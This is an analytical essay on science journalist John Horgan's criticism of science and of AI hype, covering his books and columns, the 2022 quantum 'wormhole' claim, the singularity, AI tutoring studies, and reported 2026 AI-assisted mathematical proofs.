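# John Horgan as a critic of science, and his criticism of AI hype

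## What Horgan means by criticising science

John Horgan is an American science journalist best known for *The End of Science* (1996), which argues that the age of great scientific discoveries is over. He has spent most of his career questioning the claims scientists make for their own work, and in recent years he has regularly written about artificial intelligence. He holds that AI cannot do what its promoters promise, and that it does harm even where it works. Both arguments come from a view of journalism he formed decades before chatbots, that science has enough promoters and reporters should act as its critics.

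By his own account, Horgan took degrees in English and journalism at Columbia University, then got his first job at *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for electrical engineers, without knowing what an ohm was. He worked there from 1983 to 1986 and on the staff of *Scientific American* from 1986 to 1997, when the magazine fired him in a dispute over *The End of Science*. He has taught at Stevens Institute of Technology since 2005. His column, Cross-Check, ran on *Scientific American*'s website from 2010, first as a blog and later as guest columns, and since 2023 he has published it free on his own site. The name comes from ice hockey, where a cross-check is an illegal blow with the stick. Horgan says in *About Cross-Check* that he has made a living "whacking experts" without being an expert in anything himself.

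*The End of Science* makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. In *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?*, his summary of the book for the American Physical Society's newsletter in December 1996, Horgan argues that researchers have already mapped the universe from quarks to galaxies and worked out the main story of how it produced us. He thinks that story will last because it is true, so later work can only fill in details, with "incremental, diminishing returns". His argument concerns pure science, the attempt to understand the universe, and not applied science. In his view, the large questions that remain, such as why there is something rather than nothing, probably cannot be settled by any test.

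Ambitious scientists still pursue questions that experiments cannot settle, and Horgan calls the resulting speculation ironic science. He thinks it can be interesting in the way that philosophy or literary criticism is, but it "does not converge on the truth". His main example is string theory, which treats all matter as the vibration of extremely small strings. He wrote that physicists would need an accelerator 1,000 light years around to probe the strings directly. In a 2026 interview for Flux, *Science was always threatened by human limits*, he said that he chose the term "ironic science" because "pseudoscience" seemed mean. He also said that his book *The End of Science* had not been pessimistic enough. Research on consciousness, for example, had gone backwards, from something near a shared approach to many rival theories. He made an exception for quantum computing, which he thinks might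 still bring real surprises.

### The case for critics

Horgan's view of journalism doesn't depend on any of that. Reporters may be too easy on physicists even if physics has revolutions ahead of it. *Advice to Aspiring Science Writers* (Horgan, 2023) states the view most fully, by setting out what he tells his students. He says he became a science journalist because he loved science and wanted to celebrate it, but he changed his mind early on. He argues that science is a powerful institution with "legions of promoters" and has little use for another cheerleader, his word for a journalist who celebrates science and passes on its claims untested. It needs "tough, informed critics" who can separate legitimate claims from bullshit.

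Horgan's first reason is that many findings are unreliable. Researchers compete for grants, tenure and glory, which tempts them to claim more than their data support, and journals and news media, competing for readers, spread the claims eagerly. He expects the problem to be worst in fashionable fields where there is money to be made. He cites the statistician John Ioannidis, whose *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Horgan gives the last word as "Wrong") argued mathematically in 2005 that false positives can easily outnumber true ones where studies are small, real effects are slight and many teams test many hypotheses. To his credit, Horgan adds that others have accused Ioannidis of shoddy work on Covid-19. The argument supports general wariness but not treating every field alike, since the odds that a finding is false in Ioannidis's model depend on the size of the studies and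 the plausibility of what they test. A reporter still has to find out which kind of field a given claim comes from.

Horgan rejects the view, which he ascribes to postmodernists and to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, that science cannot reach truth. He considers the germ theory of disease and the big bang theory true. But he agrees with the postmodernists that science often reflects the prejudices and interests of powerful groups, and he wants science reporters to ask what a good political or business reporter would ask: "Whose interests are served by this idea or invention?"

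Horgan says that answering this question often means following the money, and his column looks at money from commerce and the military. He takes from Marx the idea that capitalism produces constant innovation that favours people who are already wealthy, and he cites an economist's estimate that automation accounts for half or more of the growth in the American wage gap over 40 years. He also points to American medicine. The United States spends more than five times as much per person on health care as Chile, yet Chileans live longer. As for the military, Dwight Eisenhower warned in 1961 that federal money might come to dominate the nation's scholars. Horgan reports that about half of a $160 billion federal research budget now goes to military agencies, and that the Pentagon invests heavily in AI, quantum computing and neuroscience. Scientists he admires take this money and insist that it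 does not distort their work, but he doesn't believe them.

The case helps a reporter decide where to look, but it is a weaker guide to what the reporter will find, because a company can profit from a drug that works and an army can pay for sound physics. Horgan sometimes treats a reason to investigate as evidence of what an investigation would find. In a single sentence of the same column, he says that cancer mortality has "barely budged" and attributes its decline since the 1990s mainly to people giving up smoking. He then suggests that psychiatric drugs may be causing some of the rise in mental disability, on the grounds that the two have risen together. A student who took the first half of the column seriously would question that inference.

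Horgan argues that skeptics should spend less effort on beliefs such as astrology and more on the claims of mainstream science. He made this case in May 2016 at the Northeast Conference on Science and Skepticism in New York, a gathering of people committed to debunking false beliefs, in a talk published as *Dear "Skeptics," Bash Homeopathy and Bigfoot Less, Mammograms and War More*. He calls homeopathy, astrology, ghosts and Bigfoot soft targets, along with the denial of global warming or of the value of vaccines. He thinks such beliefs deserve criticism, but that the people who hold them ignore skeptics, who end up preaching to one another. Hard targets are "dubious and even harmful claims promoted by major scientists and institutions", and he said that skeptics tend to spare them.

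His hard targets included string theory and the multiverse (which he said were now plainly "pseudo-scientific"), tests for cancer, psychiatric drugs, the hunt for single genes behind complex traits, and the theory that war is rooted in human biology. He wrote that for every woman whose life a mammogram extends, up to 33 receive treatment they did not need. He also targeted the Singularity, which he described as the belief that people will soon upload their minds into computers and live forever. He noted that Google's director of engineering, Ray Kurzweil, was a believer, and called it "an apocalyptic cult, with science substituted for God". He argued that eminent scientists who promote such ideas use up credibility that science needs on subjects such as global warming.

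A target is hard, then, because of who supports the claim and how seldom anyone challenges it, whether or not the claim is false. The list also mixes quite different complaints. Nobody can test the multiverse, while researchers have tested mammograms at length and disagree about the balance of benefit and harm. The distinction also depends on skeptics having neglected the hard targets, which Steven Novella, one of the conference's hosts, flatly denied in The NESS's *John Horgan is "Skeptical of Skeptics"* (2016).

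### A wormhole in a quantum computer

An episode in physics shows how Horgan criticises science. On 30 November 2022 *Nature* published "Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor", a paper by physicists at Caltech, Harvard, MIT, Fermilab and Google. A wormhole is a tunnel between distant parts of space and time. Einstein's theory of gravity permits wormholes, but nobody has observed one. A Reuters report, quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Build 'Baby' Wormhole*, described two simulated black holes and a message passing between them. It attributed the phrase "baby wormhole" to Maria Spiropulu of Caltech, a leader of the work. In a video from the science magazine *Quanta* she went further: "It opens, you really can go through."

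Horgan (2023) explained in *Physicists Teleport Bullshit Through "Wormhole"!* what the group had actually done. (The column appeared before the date on his site, since Splice Today's *Reality and Hype in the 2020s* (2022) praised it on 19 December.) The researchers used nine qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, on a Google machine called Sycamore. An ordinary computer can do anything nine qubits can. The team used the qubits to run a very simple mathematical model of two black holes joined by a wormhole, and moved information from one side of the model to the other by quantum teleportation. This known effect relies on entanglement, the link that keeps quantum particles correlated even when they are far apart.

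Horgan could see only one argument that the simulation had produced a real wormhole. About ten years earlier, the theorists Juan Maldacena and Leonard Susskind had proposed that wormholes underlie entanglement. If they are right, wormholes join the entangled particles in the computer, and the group did make one. But nobody has confirmed the proposal, so the argument "assumes what it purports to prove". On the same grounds, any laboratory that entangles two particles could also claim to have made a wormhole, without running the simulation.

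The wormhole claim has a better defence than the one Horgan considered. 4 gravitons' *Simulated Wormholes for My Real Friends, Real Wormholes for My Simulated Friends* (2022), a post on a physics blog, explains that physicists sometimes have two descriptions of one system that look nothing alike but agree in every measurable respect. The group had built a quantum system whose second description is a wormhole. On this reading, the experiment opened no tunnel in our own space and will never lead to anyone travelling through one, but the word "wormhole" was not an outright fiction. The physicist Matt Strassler (2022) denied that the team had simulated a wormhole or even made a baby step towards it, though he allowed that they might have made a far smaller step towards a toy version. He congratulated them on a novel paper and called the press coverage "wildly, spectacularly overblown".

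The defence from double description holds only if the small system on the chip really has a gravitational description, and other physicists soon questioned that. After a reanalysis of the experiment, John Preskill of Caltech, who had no part in either study, said that the evidence for a gravitational interpretation "is weakening", according to a news report preserved by The Mail Archive. The original team posted a reply to its critics, which the Columbia physicist Peter Woit noted in his blog post *Not Quite What Happened*. So Horgan was right about the headline claim, and the more careful version of it is also in doubt.

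For the physics in his column, Horgan relied on Woit, who called the claim of an actual wormhole a "publicity stunt", and on the quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson, who said that by such reasoning one could bring a wormhole into existence with pen and paper. Horgan's own contribution was the point about circular reasoning, which takes no mathematics to see. This division of labour is sensible for a writer without scientific training, but it works best when qualified people are already objecting in public.

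### Critic, journalist, and who pays

Horgan usually calls himself a science journalist. The phrase opens the biography on his website, and in the 2016 talk he said, "I'm a science journalist. I don't celebrate science, I criticize it". He uses the label "science critic" less often. The title of a 2019 interview with the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff, *We Should All Be Science Critics*, applies it to everybody. He applies it to himself in the title of an April 2025 column, *Being a Science Critic When Science Is Imperiled*, where he writes that he is "akin to a literary critic" and that he studies and judges science because he loves it.

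In the same column, Horgan doubts whether his role as a critic of science still fits the times. He had always defended it by saying that science was strong enough to take criticism. In the 1990s he told this to physicists and engineers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, some of whom accused him of endangering their livelihoods. By 2025 the Trump administration was cutting funds for the agency and for much other American research, and Horgan wrote that "knocking science now feels like kicking it when it's down". He did not give up the role, but he ended the column by wondering what a literary critic is supposed to do while others ban and burn books.

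A year later, on 23 June 2026, Springer Nature announced that it was selling Horgan's old magazine, *Scientific American*, to LabX Media Group, a Canadian company that also owns *Discover*, and 15 members of staff lost their jobs. The seller's press release, *Springer Nature to divest its consumer media businesses* (2026), says that the company wanted to concentrate on research, health and education publishing. In the Writers Guild of America East's *WGAE-Scientific American Union Statement on Springer Nature's Sale and Layoffs* (2026), the staff pointed out that the sale came three days before the count of their vote on forming a union, called it union-busting, and said they had reason to believe that Springer Nature feared reprisals from the Trump administration for their reporting. The motive is the union's inference, but it has some basis. Gizmodo's *Trump Reportedly Cuts Funding for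 Publisher of Prestigious Nature Journals* had earlier relayed a report that the administration had cancelled contracts with the company worth millions.

In *Scientific American and the Collapse of Science Journalism*, Horgan (2026) sided with the staff and disclosed his own history with the magazine, which had employed him, fired him and taken him back. He says it fired him because its advertising executives thought his book was bad for business. His main witness was Dan Vergano, a senior editor among the 15, who described corporate interference before the sale. In May 2025 Vergano's opinion column had run under a headline saying that the United States was heading toward a dictatorship, and soon afterwards management ended opinion columns by staff. Vergano feared that the new owner would fill the magazine with sponsored content. Horgan adds in a postscript that *Scientific American* was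 still covering science policy after the sale. In *SciAm is on the move* (Scientific American, 2026), the new editor in chief, Jeanna Bryner, promised to "enlighten and delight" readers with today's equivalents of the double helix. That sounds more like the job Horgan first wanted than the one he ended up doing, though she also hopes to inspire readers to "ask hard questions".

Economics matters more than tone to the critic's role. Vergano argues, and Horgan agrees, that a program like ChatGPT can easily write a "study says" story, which summarises a new paper. These stories have long been a staple of science journalism, and they are the cheapest kind to produce and usually the least critical. When a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the editor of *USA Today* walked over to Vergano to ask how bad things were, and Vergano, who has an engineering degree, was qualified to answer.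 To have that kind of judgement available in an emergency, a newspaper has to employ such reporters every year. Stevens pays Horgan to teach, so he can keep criticising experts in a column he gives away, but most of the "skilled, tough journalists" he calls for need a newsroom to employ them.

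## His case that AI cannot do what is promised

One of Horgan's favourite stories about AI is about a forecast he helped to publish. In 1984, at *IEEE Spectrum*, he edited an article by Frederick Hayes-Roth, a computer scientist who expected AI to soon replace lawyers, doctors, financial experts and other professionals. Hayes-Roth, Wallich and colleagues' *The machine as partner of the new professional* (1984), a collection in that June's issue, made the same forecast in its subtitle, which said that expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules) "may soon usurp human roles". Soon afterwards the field entered an AI winter, a period when disappointment with AI reduces funding and interest.

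In 1998, while researching his book *The Undiscovered Mind*, Horgan tracked Hayes-Roth down and asked how the predictions had held up. Hayes-Roth laughed and told him, "You've got a mean streak." He conceded that AI had fallen short, and explained that engineers could not easily adapt a program built for one specialised task, such as chess, to any other task. He called this "nonrecurrent engineering". Horgan opens his December 2020 *Scientific American* column, *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, with this exchange.

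The story is a good reason to distrust predictions about what AI will soon do. It is weaker evidence about what machines can ever do, because Hayes-Roth was explaining the limits of the programs he knew. To show that machines in general have limits, Horgan needed an argument about minds.

### The neural code

He made that argument in June 2008, when *IEEE Spectrum* published an issue on the singularity, a predicted point when machine intelligence surpasses or merges with human intelligence and transforms human life. According to the magazine's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editors had looked mostly for writers who had not publicly embraced or rejected "singularity dogma". Horgan, who was 54 and had a bad knee, wrote in *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008) that he would love to believe in it. The believers he discussed, including Ray Kurzweil and the writer Vernor Vinge, expected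 people first to put chips in their brains and later to leave their bodies and live on as software. Vinge expected this by 2030 at the latest.

Horgan grants the believers a good deal about hardware. They assume that a brain has about a quadrillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and that each handles about 10 electrical pulses a second. If one pulse counts as one operation of a computer, the sum is

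10¹⁵ synapses × 10 pulses per second = 10¹⁶ operations per second.

In 2008 IBM's Blue Gene/P could reach 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, in a configuration that no customer had yet ordered. Horgan agreed that supercomputers would pass the brain's estimated speed within a decade if the trend continued. Some had passed it by 2016, when he updated the essay for *Scientific American* as *The Singularity and the Neural Code*.

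Horgan argues that computing speed is not enough. To run a mind on a computer, engineers would also need the neural code, the unknown rules by which the activity of brain cells becomes perception, memory and thought. Neuroscientists have proposed many candidates but have not agreed on one. In the 1930s Edgar Adrian found that sensory nerve cells fire faster as a stimulus grows stronger, which suggests a "rate code" based on how often cells fire. Horgan compares this to communicating only by humming at different pitches. In a "temporal code" the timing of the pulses matters too, so the sequences 010101 and 100011 mean different things, although they would be the same in a rate code because each contains three pulses. Other proposals hold that meaning lies in large groups of cells that fire together. The neuroscientist Christof Koch and the surgeon Itzhak Fried reported evidence against this.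 They recorded from electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy and found single cells that responded to pictures of a particular person, such as Bill Clinton.

Koch told Horgan that there may be no universal code, since brains seem to invent new ones as they need them. The British neurobiologist Steven Rose suspects that brains also process information through genes and hormones, in which case the sum above leaves out most of the processing. Rose also imagined a "cerebroscope", a device that records everything happening in a brain. Suppose it recorded his brain as he watched a red bus come down the street. He argued that it could not reveal what he felt, because a bus had nearly run him over as a child and his response depended on that history. Scientists would need a record of his whole life to interpret the reading.

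Horgan concludes from this that each mind is "fundamentally irreducible, unpredictable, inexplicable", and certainly too complicated to extract from a brain and move elsewhere. In his view, people who expect such a transfer soon are not reasoning from the science. He calls the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision", and borrows the novelist Ken MacLeod's name for it, "the rapture for nerds".

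### Copying a mind and building a capable machine

Much of this holds up as an argument against uploading. Engineers who don't know which features of a brain's activity carry its thoughts don't know what a copy would have to preserve, and faster chips won't solve that problem. But Rose's bus example supports less than Horgan concludes from it. The cerebroscope needs Rose's life history because it has to translate his brain activity for somebody else. A copy wouldn't have to translate anything, since whatever the childhood accident left in his brain would be copied too. Not knowing how much detail a copy needs is a serious obstacle to uploading, but it doesn't make a mind irreducible.

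The larger difficulty is that the singularity doesn't require reading or uploading anyone's brain. *IEEE on The Singularity* (2008), a post on the blog Thinking as a Hobby, quotes the definition from Glenn Zorpette's introduction to the same issue of the magazine: the singularity begins shortly after engineers build a computer with greater-than-human intelligence, which then produces still smarter successors. Horgan's argument applies to this version only if a machine must work like a brain to match what a brain can do, and he doesn't argue for that premise.

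Horgan's evidence was the state of the art in 2008. He cited Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who admitted that computers lacked the common sense of a toddler. Horgan added that they could not even tell cats from dogs unless somebody "explicitly and painstakingly programmed" them to. Programs now learn to do this from labelled photographs, and their makers did not have to crack the neural code first. Horgan's June 2026 piece *An AI-Hater Tries to Learn the Math That Underlies AI* quotes Anil Ananthaswamy's book on machine learning, which explains that fairly simple mathematics lets computers find patterns in data "without being explicitly programmed to do so".

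Brain science did contribute to AI, since early researchers tried to imitate what they thought nerve cells did, as Horgan (2026) notes in *Okay, AI Is Cool. But I Still Loathe It*. Ananthaswamy speculates that the same mathematics might underlie human and machine intelligence. But a rough model of a nerve cell was enough to start from. Koch, one of Horgan's main sources on the difficulty of the code, hadn't ruled this out. In the same 2008 issue, he and Tononi predicted that people would eventually create even consciousness artificially, and not necessarily by reverse-engineering the human brain.

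### A cult, a business or a guess

Horgan continued to attack the singularity as a faith, publishing an essay called "Science Cult" in 2009. Carl Zimmer, another science writer with little patience for hype, called the essay "devastating" in Scientific American, then went to a gathering of believers in the singularity to see for himself.

Horgan's 2010 column *Singularity Schtick* responds to a long, friendly profile of Kurzweil in the *New York Times*. The profile listed rich and clever admirers, and Horgan replies that he knows clever Catholics and Buddhists too, which doesn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. He also disputes Kurzweil's argument that the brain is far simpler than it looks because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answers that genetics and neuroscience had spent up to two decades finding deeper layers of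 complexity. He adds that ten years after the first draft of the human genome, medicine had seen little of the promised benefit, and attempts to treat Alzheimer's disease had mostly failed.

This is a good reply to a man who was promising immortality and selling health supplements. It is weaker on intelligence, since a short program can produce something very hard to repair, and a failed drug trial is little evidence of what computers can learn. Horgan also wonders whether Kurzweil still believes his own prophecies or repeats them to sell books, courses and pills, but his only evidence is the products themselves. He calls one skeptic, the physicist Jonathan Huebner, as "kooky" as Kurzweil for thinking that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916. This is a little surprising from Horgan, who wrote *The End of Science*, although that book was about pure science and not inventions.

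The philosopher John Messerly disputes the charge that the singularity is a religious idea. In *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, Messerly (2016) objects that a belief can come from yearning and still be true. Horgan himself had said that cracking the neural code could in principle make uploading real. Messerly considers the singularity science fiction for now, but not pseudoscience. He seems right about the idea, while Horgan is right to doubt the timetable, which in 2008 rested on little more than the growth of computing power. The Thinking as a Hobby post adds that people who declare that something will never happen, such as human flight, often look silly later.

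### The evidence of 2020

By December 2020 Horgan had better evidence, much of it from inside the field. That January, a team at Google Health had reported in *Nature* that its program diagnosed breast cancer better than humans did. In October a group led by Benjamin Haibe-Kains, who studies genomics with computers, objected that the paper gave too few details of its methods and code for anyone else to test it. Haibe-Kains called the paper "more an advertisement for cool technology" than a reproducible study. Horgan also cited a review that found only 15 percent of AI studies shared their code.

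He also cited the technology analyst Jeffrey Funk, who examined 40 start-ups applying AI to health care, manufacturing, finance and other industries and judged many of them much less valuable to society than the hype suggested. *Science* had reported that progress had stalled in some areas, such as information retrieval. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind the boom, complained that machines learned narrowly, needed too much data and still made stupid mistakes. The entrepreneur and writer Gary Marcus warned of another AI winter if investors felt misled.

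These are the questions a science critic should ask. The objection about code is the best of them, but it concerns what outsiders can check, not whether Google's program worked. Funk's verdict covers only a set of companies at one moment. Nothing in the column supports a limit on what AI could later do, and one item in it was some evidence against one. Horgan mentions GPT-3, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next), which a *New York Times* columnist had found "amazing, spooky, humbling and more than a little terrifying". He gives this as an example of people who fear that AI is moving too fast, then turns to the experts pushing back. Two years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on a descendant of GPT-3.

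Horgan ends the column by predicting that machines "will never equal, let alone surpass, our intelligence", which he calls "my guess, and my hope". His reason, as in 2008, is that our minds remain as mysterious as ever. But people can build a machine that outdoes them at a task without understanding how they do the task themselves. He adds that computers will always remain "mere machines", so he may have meant something other than performance, perhaps an inner life. In July 2026 he wrote that nobody can settle whether an AI is conscious, since he cannot be certain even about other people. If so, his guess cannot be tested, and it fits his own description of "ironic science", the term he uses for untestable ideas in physics.

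### Larson on prediction without understanding

Erik Larson gave Horgan a more precise argument. Larson trained in computer science and philosophy and founded two AI companies with support from the Pentagon's research agency. Horgan cited his book, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), before it came out. In October 2023 Larson spoke at Stevens at Horgan's invitation, and Horgan (2023) summarised the talk in *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype*.

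Larson began by conceding that ChatGPT had surprised him. It had overcome problems with language that he had predicted in his book would not be solved soon. He had long believed that a machine could not converse well without abduction, which means inferring the most probable cause of an observation. Someone who sees a wet street infers rain, although a leaking tanker or a broken hydrant would also explain it. Choosing among these explanations requires a model of how the world works, including what water is and how it behaves. Larson said that ChatGPT has no such model and works by induction, composing replies from patterns in the text that people have written.

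He thought this explained the program's strangest failures. It could correctly infer that a woman who shot her co-workers minutes after being suspended did so because of the suspension. But it also tended to invent causal links between unrelated events, and when asked to justify a ridiculous answer, it made up a justification. Larson called the flaw "fatal" for crucial tasks because nobody could predict which questions would trigger it. He acknowledged that humans err too, but said ChatGPT "occasionally becomes a completely insane thing". He concluded that it probably would not lead to general intelligence.

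Some of Larson's complaints were about ChatGPT as it was in one particular month. He said that it knew nothing after January 2022 and had "almost zero value" for reasoning about the present, but Horgan's own postscript reports that Microsoft had already connected it to a search engine. Larson also said that businesses had been slow to adopt it. By July 2026 Horgan was writing that almost everyone he knew used AI "almost all the time for almost everything". This describes only his circle, and heavy use doesn't prove that companies earn money from AI, so Funk's question about value is separate from Larson's about adoption.

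### Two proofs in November 2026

The claim about a dead end has fared worst. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP within about four hours of each other. Gil (2026) explains the idea in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* with two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For the grid with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, the determinant is

1·5·9 + 2·6·7 + 3·4·8 − 3·5·7 − 2·4·9 − 1·6·8 = 0,

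and the permanent is the same expression with every minus sign turned into a plus, which gives 450. For large grids there are shortcuts to the determinant that use only additions and multiplications, and their number grows moderately with the size of the grid. The new result proves that no such shortcut exists for the permanent. It is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the most famous open conjecture in computer science.

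Zhang (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* ("Two big AI companies publish proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day") that an internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's large language model, found the company's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Tom Gur of Cambridge said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. Varun Kanade of Oxford cautioned that P versus NP itself would still need new methods.

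A few days earlier, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers occur. He made the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. Within a day, volunteers had rebuilt the code dozens of times, confirmed that it proved the right statement, and run the proof through several independent checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in it.

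These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that machines trained on text can only rearrange what people have already written. Scott Aaronson joked about that idea in the title of a post, "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis", which Torres (2026) lists in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Critics use "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings words together without understanding them. Developers now also train such models in ways other than predicting text, so Larson could say that text prediction alone did not produce these results. Hayes-Roth's explanation from 1998 is also out of date. Claude can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems, so it can carry skill from one task to another, which chess programs could not do.

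Larson's worry about unforeseeable failures holds up better because of how these proofs were produced. He had complained that ChatGPT had "nothing that it can fall back on" when an answer sounded wacky. In mathematics it can fall back on Lean, which rejects a false step however fluent the model's argument. Torres's digest also describes Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. Success under those conditions proves great ability, but it doesn't help a lawyer recognize when a chatbot has invented a precedent. Horgan gave a smaller example of his own in July 2026. When his son's dump truck broke down, ChatGPT suggested three possible fixes, and the first one worked. Finding the likely cause of a breakdown is abduction, the kind of reasoning that Larson said needed a model of the world, and here ChatGPT's suggestions could be tested on the truck.

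The complaint about undisclosed code matters less for proofs. Outsiders cannot inspect the internal model that proved VP ≠ VNP, but they can check its proof without knowing how the model works. To check a claim that a program reads scans better than doctors, they have to test the program itself or see the details of a test. Haibe-Kains's demand therefore still makes sense in medicine, however well the programs turn out to work.

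Horgan now responds to such discoveries by saying that AI may help "a few good scientists" find a few things, while it helps fools and frauds produce nonsense faster. In his June 2026 column, he hypothesizes that if signals grow linearly and noise grows exponentially, the signals will eventually become undetectable. Exponential growth does eventually overtake linear growth, but he gives no measurements of either signals or noise. His conclusion also assumes that people get no better at filtering, though AI may help them with that. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page, human-written draft by another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

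## His case that AI does harm even where it works

For decades Horgan doubted that AI could do what its promoters promised, but in June 2026 he changed his main complaint. At the end of *AI Ain't Gonna Save Higher Ed* (2026), he wrote that AI does some things better than people, and that this is why he considers it "catastrophic for science, math and the institutions that sustain them". By this argument, AI becomes more dangerous to scientists and teachers as it gets better at their jobs.

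Horgan had been moving toward this view for some time. In *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?*, Horgan (2023) was still skeptical of some claims for AI, but he thought machines were "already replacing" mathematicians, as they had replaced bank tellers and travel agents. He pictured mathematics as a car factory where robots do the heavy lifting, a few technicians watch them, and the owners get richer. He had raised the worry in his 1993 article "The Death of Proof", where he asked whether the great mathematicians of the next century would be made of silicon. According to Aaronson, in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, the article drew one of the largest volumes of angry mail in *Scientific American*'s history. When Horgan revisited it 26 years later, experts told him that proofs were doing fine, and he conceded the point in *Okay, Maybe Proofs Aren't Dying After All*.

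### Teaching and understanding

The June column begins with a student Horgan calls Ian, who was too embarrassed to ask questions in his mathematics classes. He asked ChatGPT instead and aced the courses. When a teaching assistant gave him 89 on the final exam, ChatGPT told him he deserved more. His professor agreed and raised the grade to 96. Ian then wrote a paper for Horgan's humanities course on whether anyone will need human math teachers.

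Ian cited a 2025 study of Harvard physics students, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, by Gregory Kestin and colleagues. It compared an AI tutor with classes in which students work through problems with instructors on hand. Horgan wrongly describes it as a comparison with human tutoring, although he quotes a sentence from the paper that includes the phrase "in-class active learning". The study was published in *Scientific Reports*, not in *Nature* as Horgan says, though the two journals have the same publisher. The researchers taught 194 students two lessons in successive weeks. Half the students took the first lesson with an AI tutor at home and the other half went to class, and then the groups swapped. The median test score was 2.75 before a lesson. Afterwards it was 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class, so the gain was more than twice as large with the tutor. The median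 student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with an hour in class.

The result is strong, but it doesn't show that AI beats a human tutor, because no student had one. Some of the advantage may come from individual attention, which a lecturer with a full room can't give. The researchers had also supplied their AI tutor with worked solutions, so it was more reliable than the plain chatbot Ian used. They tested students straight after each lesson, so the scores are weak evidence of what they remembered a month later. Horgan raises none of these points. He objects that the researchers used ChatGPT for "surface-level grammatical input" and wonders whether he can trust them, but help with grammar doesn't change test scores.

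Horgan fears that universities short of money will replace professors with AI. As a professor, he has an obvious interest in the matter. A former student, Steve Sagona, told him on Facebook that professors had discovered how much they cared about students only once their own jobs were in danger. Horgan called this harsh and replied that there are good teachers as well as burned-out ones. In his columns, he writes that his employer, Stevens, is committing itself to AI with a new AI major and a new school devoted to the subject, and he points out that technology companies are laying off the kind of worker the major will train.

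Horgan worries that people will stop understanding research. He cites a report in *Science* in which veteran astrophysicists fear that young colleagues who depend on AI will never develop skills in mathematics and reasoning. Their fear is compatible with the Harvard result, since a tutor that explains a problem and a program that solves it for you can have opposite effects on what you learn.

In the 2023 column, Horgan drew on Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia, to argue that understanding matters. Harris regards mathematics as a free, creative activity, pursued like art for the joy of insight, and fears that proof-checking software will encourage people to see mathematics as a product. Horgan compared scientists who rely on machines to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a manual, without understanding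 them. But mathematicians have also had trouble understanding a proof written without AI. Specialists argued for a decade over whether Shinichi Mochizuki's 2012 proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory, worked.

Philosophers disagree about what mathematical understanding is, so it is also unclear what would be lost. An essay in Boston Review surveys recent attempts to define it, such as the ability to reconstruct the plan behind a proof or to carry out reasoning successfully. A machine might meet the second definition. If Harris is right that the value lies in a person's experience of insight, no machine can supply it, but a machine's proof doesn't prevent anyone from seeking it. The practical threat is to the salaries that let people spend their lives seeking it.

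The Leiden Declaration, a statement by an international group of mathematicians, raises more concrete questions about who answers for the errors in a proof made by a company's private model, who gets the credit, and how anyone can tell a new idea from an unattributed reworking of an old one. Its signatories urge colleagues to consider the ethical consequences of their research and to withdraw from harmful work. Horgan thinks their main concern is that automation will displace the human experience of exploring and learning, but the passages he quotes are mostly about access, responsibility and credit. Those issues became pressing in November 2026, when a company's unreleased model produced a major proof.

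Horgan is unfair to the mathematician Terence Tao, one of the declaration's supporters. He predicts that AI firms will expect the experts they pay to act as shills, then immediately writes "Speaking of shills" and introduces Tao, who has praised AI teaching assistants and said that graduate students who refuse AI may have fewer opportunities. Horgan offers no evidence that anyone paid Tao for these opinions, and he then acknowledges that Tao urges caution and endorsed the declaration.

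### Who gains

On 28 April 2026 Horgan's school at Stevens hosted a talk by Emily Bender, a linguist who studies language-processing programs. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con* (2025), which argues that companies use hype to deceive the public. In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, Horgan (2026) says that he will "summarize and elaborate on" Bender's points, and he mixes her points with his own. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) helps to tell them apart.

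Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from the start. A program that predicts the shape of a protein has little in common with a chatbot, and calling both AI suggests a single machine that can learn anything. Chatbots strengthen that impression because people make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it. She also argues that companies hide the human work in their products and use automation to obscure who is responsible for a decision. Horgan adds his own interviews with AI's founders, compares AI executives to mobsters, and suspects that news organisations have been bought.

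Bender's argument is hard to reconcile with Horgan's. She doubts that the systems work as their makers say, and six weeks after reporting her talk he was calling AI catastrophic because it works so well. A program that only appears to do mathematics can't make mathematicians obsolete. Bender's best example, translation, avoids this problem. After ChatGPT appeared, translators got less work, and clients offered them jobs correcting machine translations, which paid less than translating from scratch but weren't correspondingly easier. The translators lost income because clients thought the machine was good enough, whether or not it was as good as a human translator.

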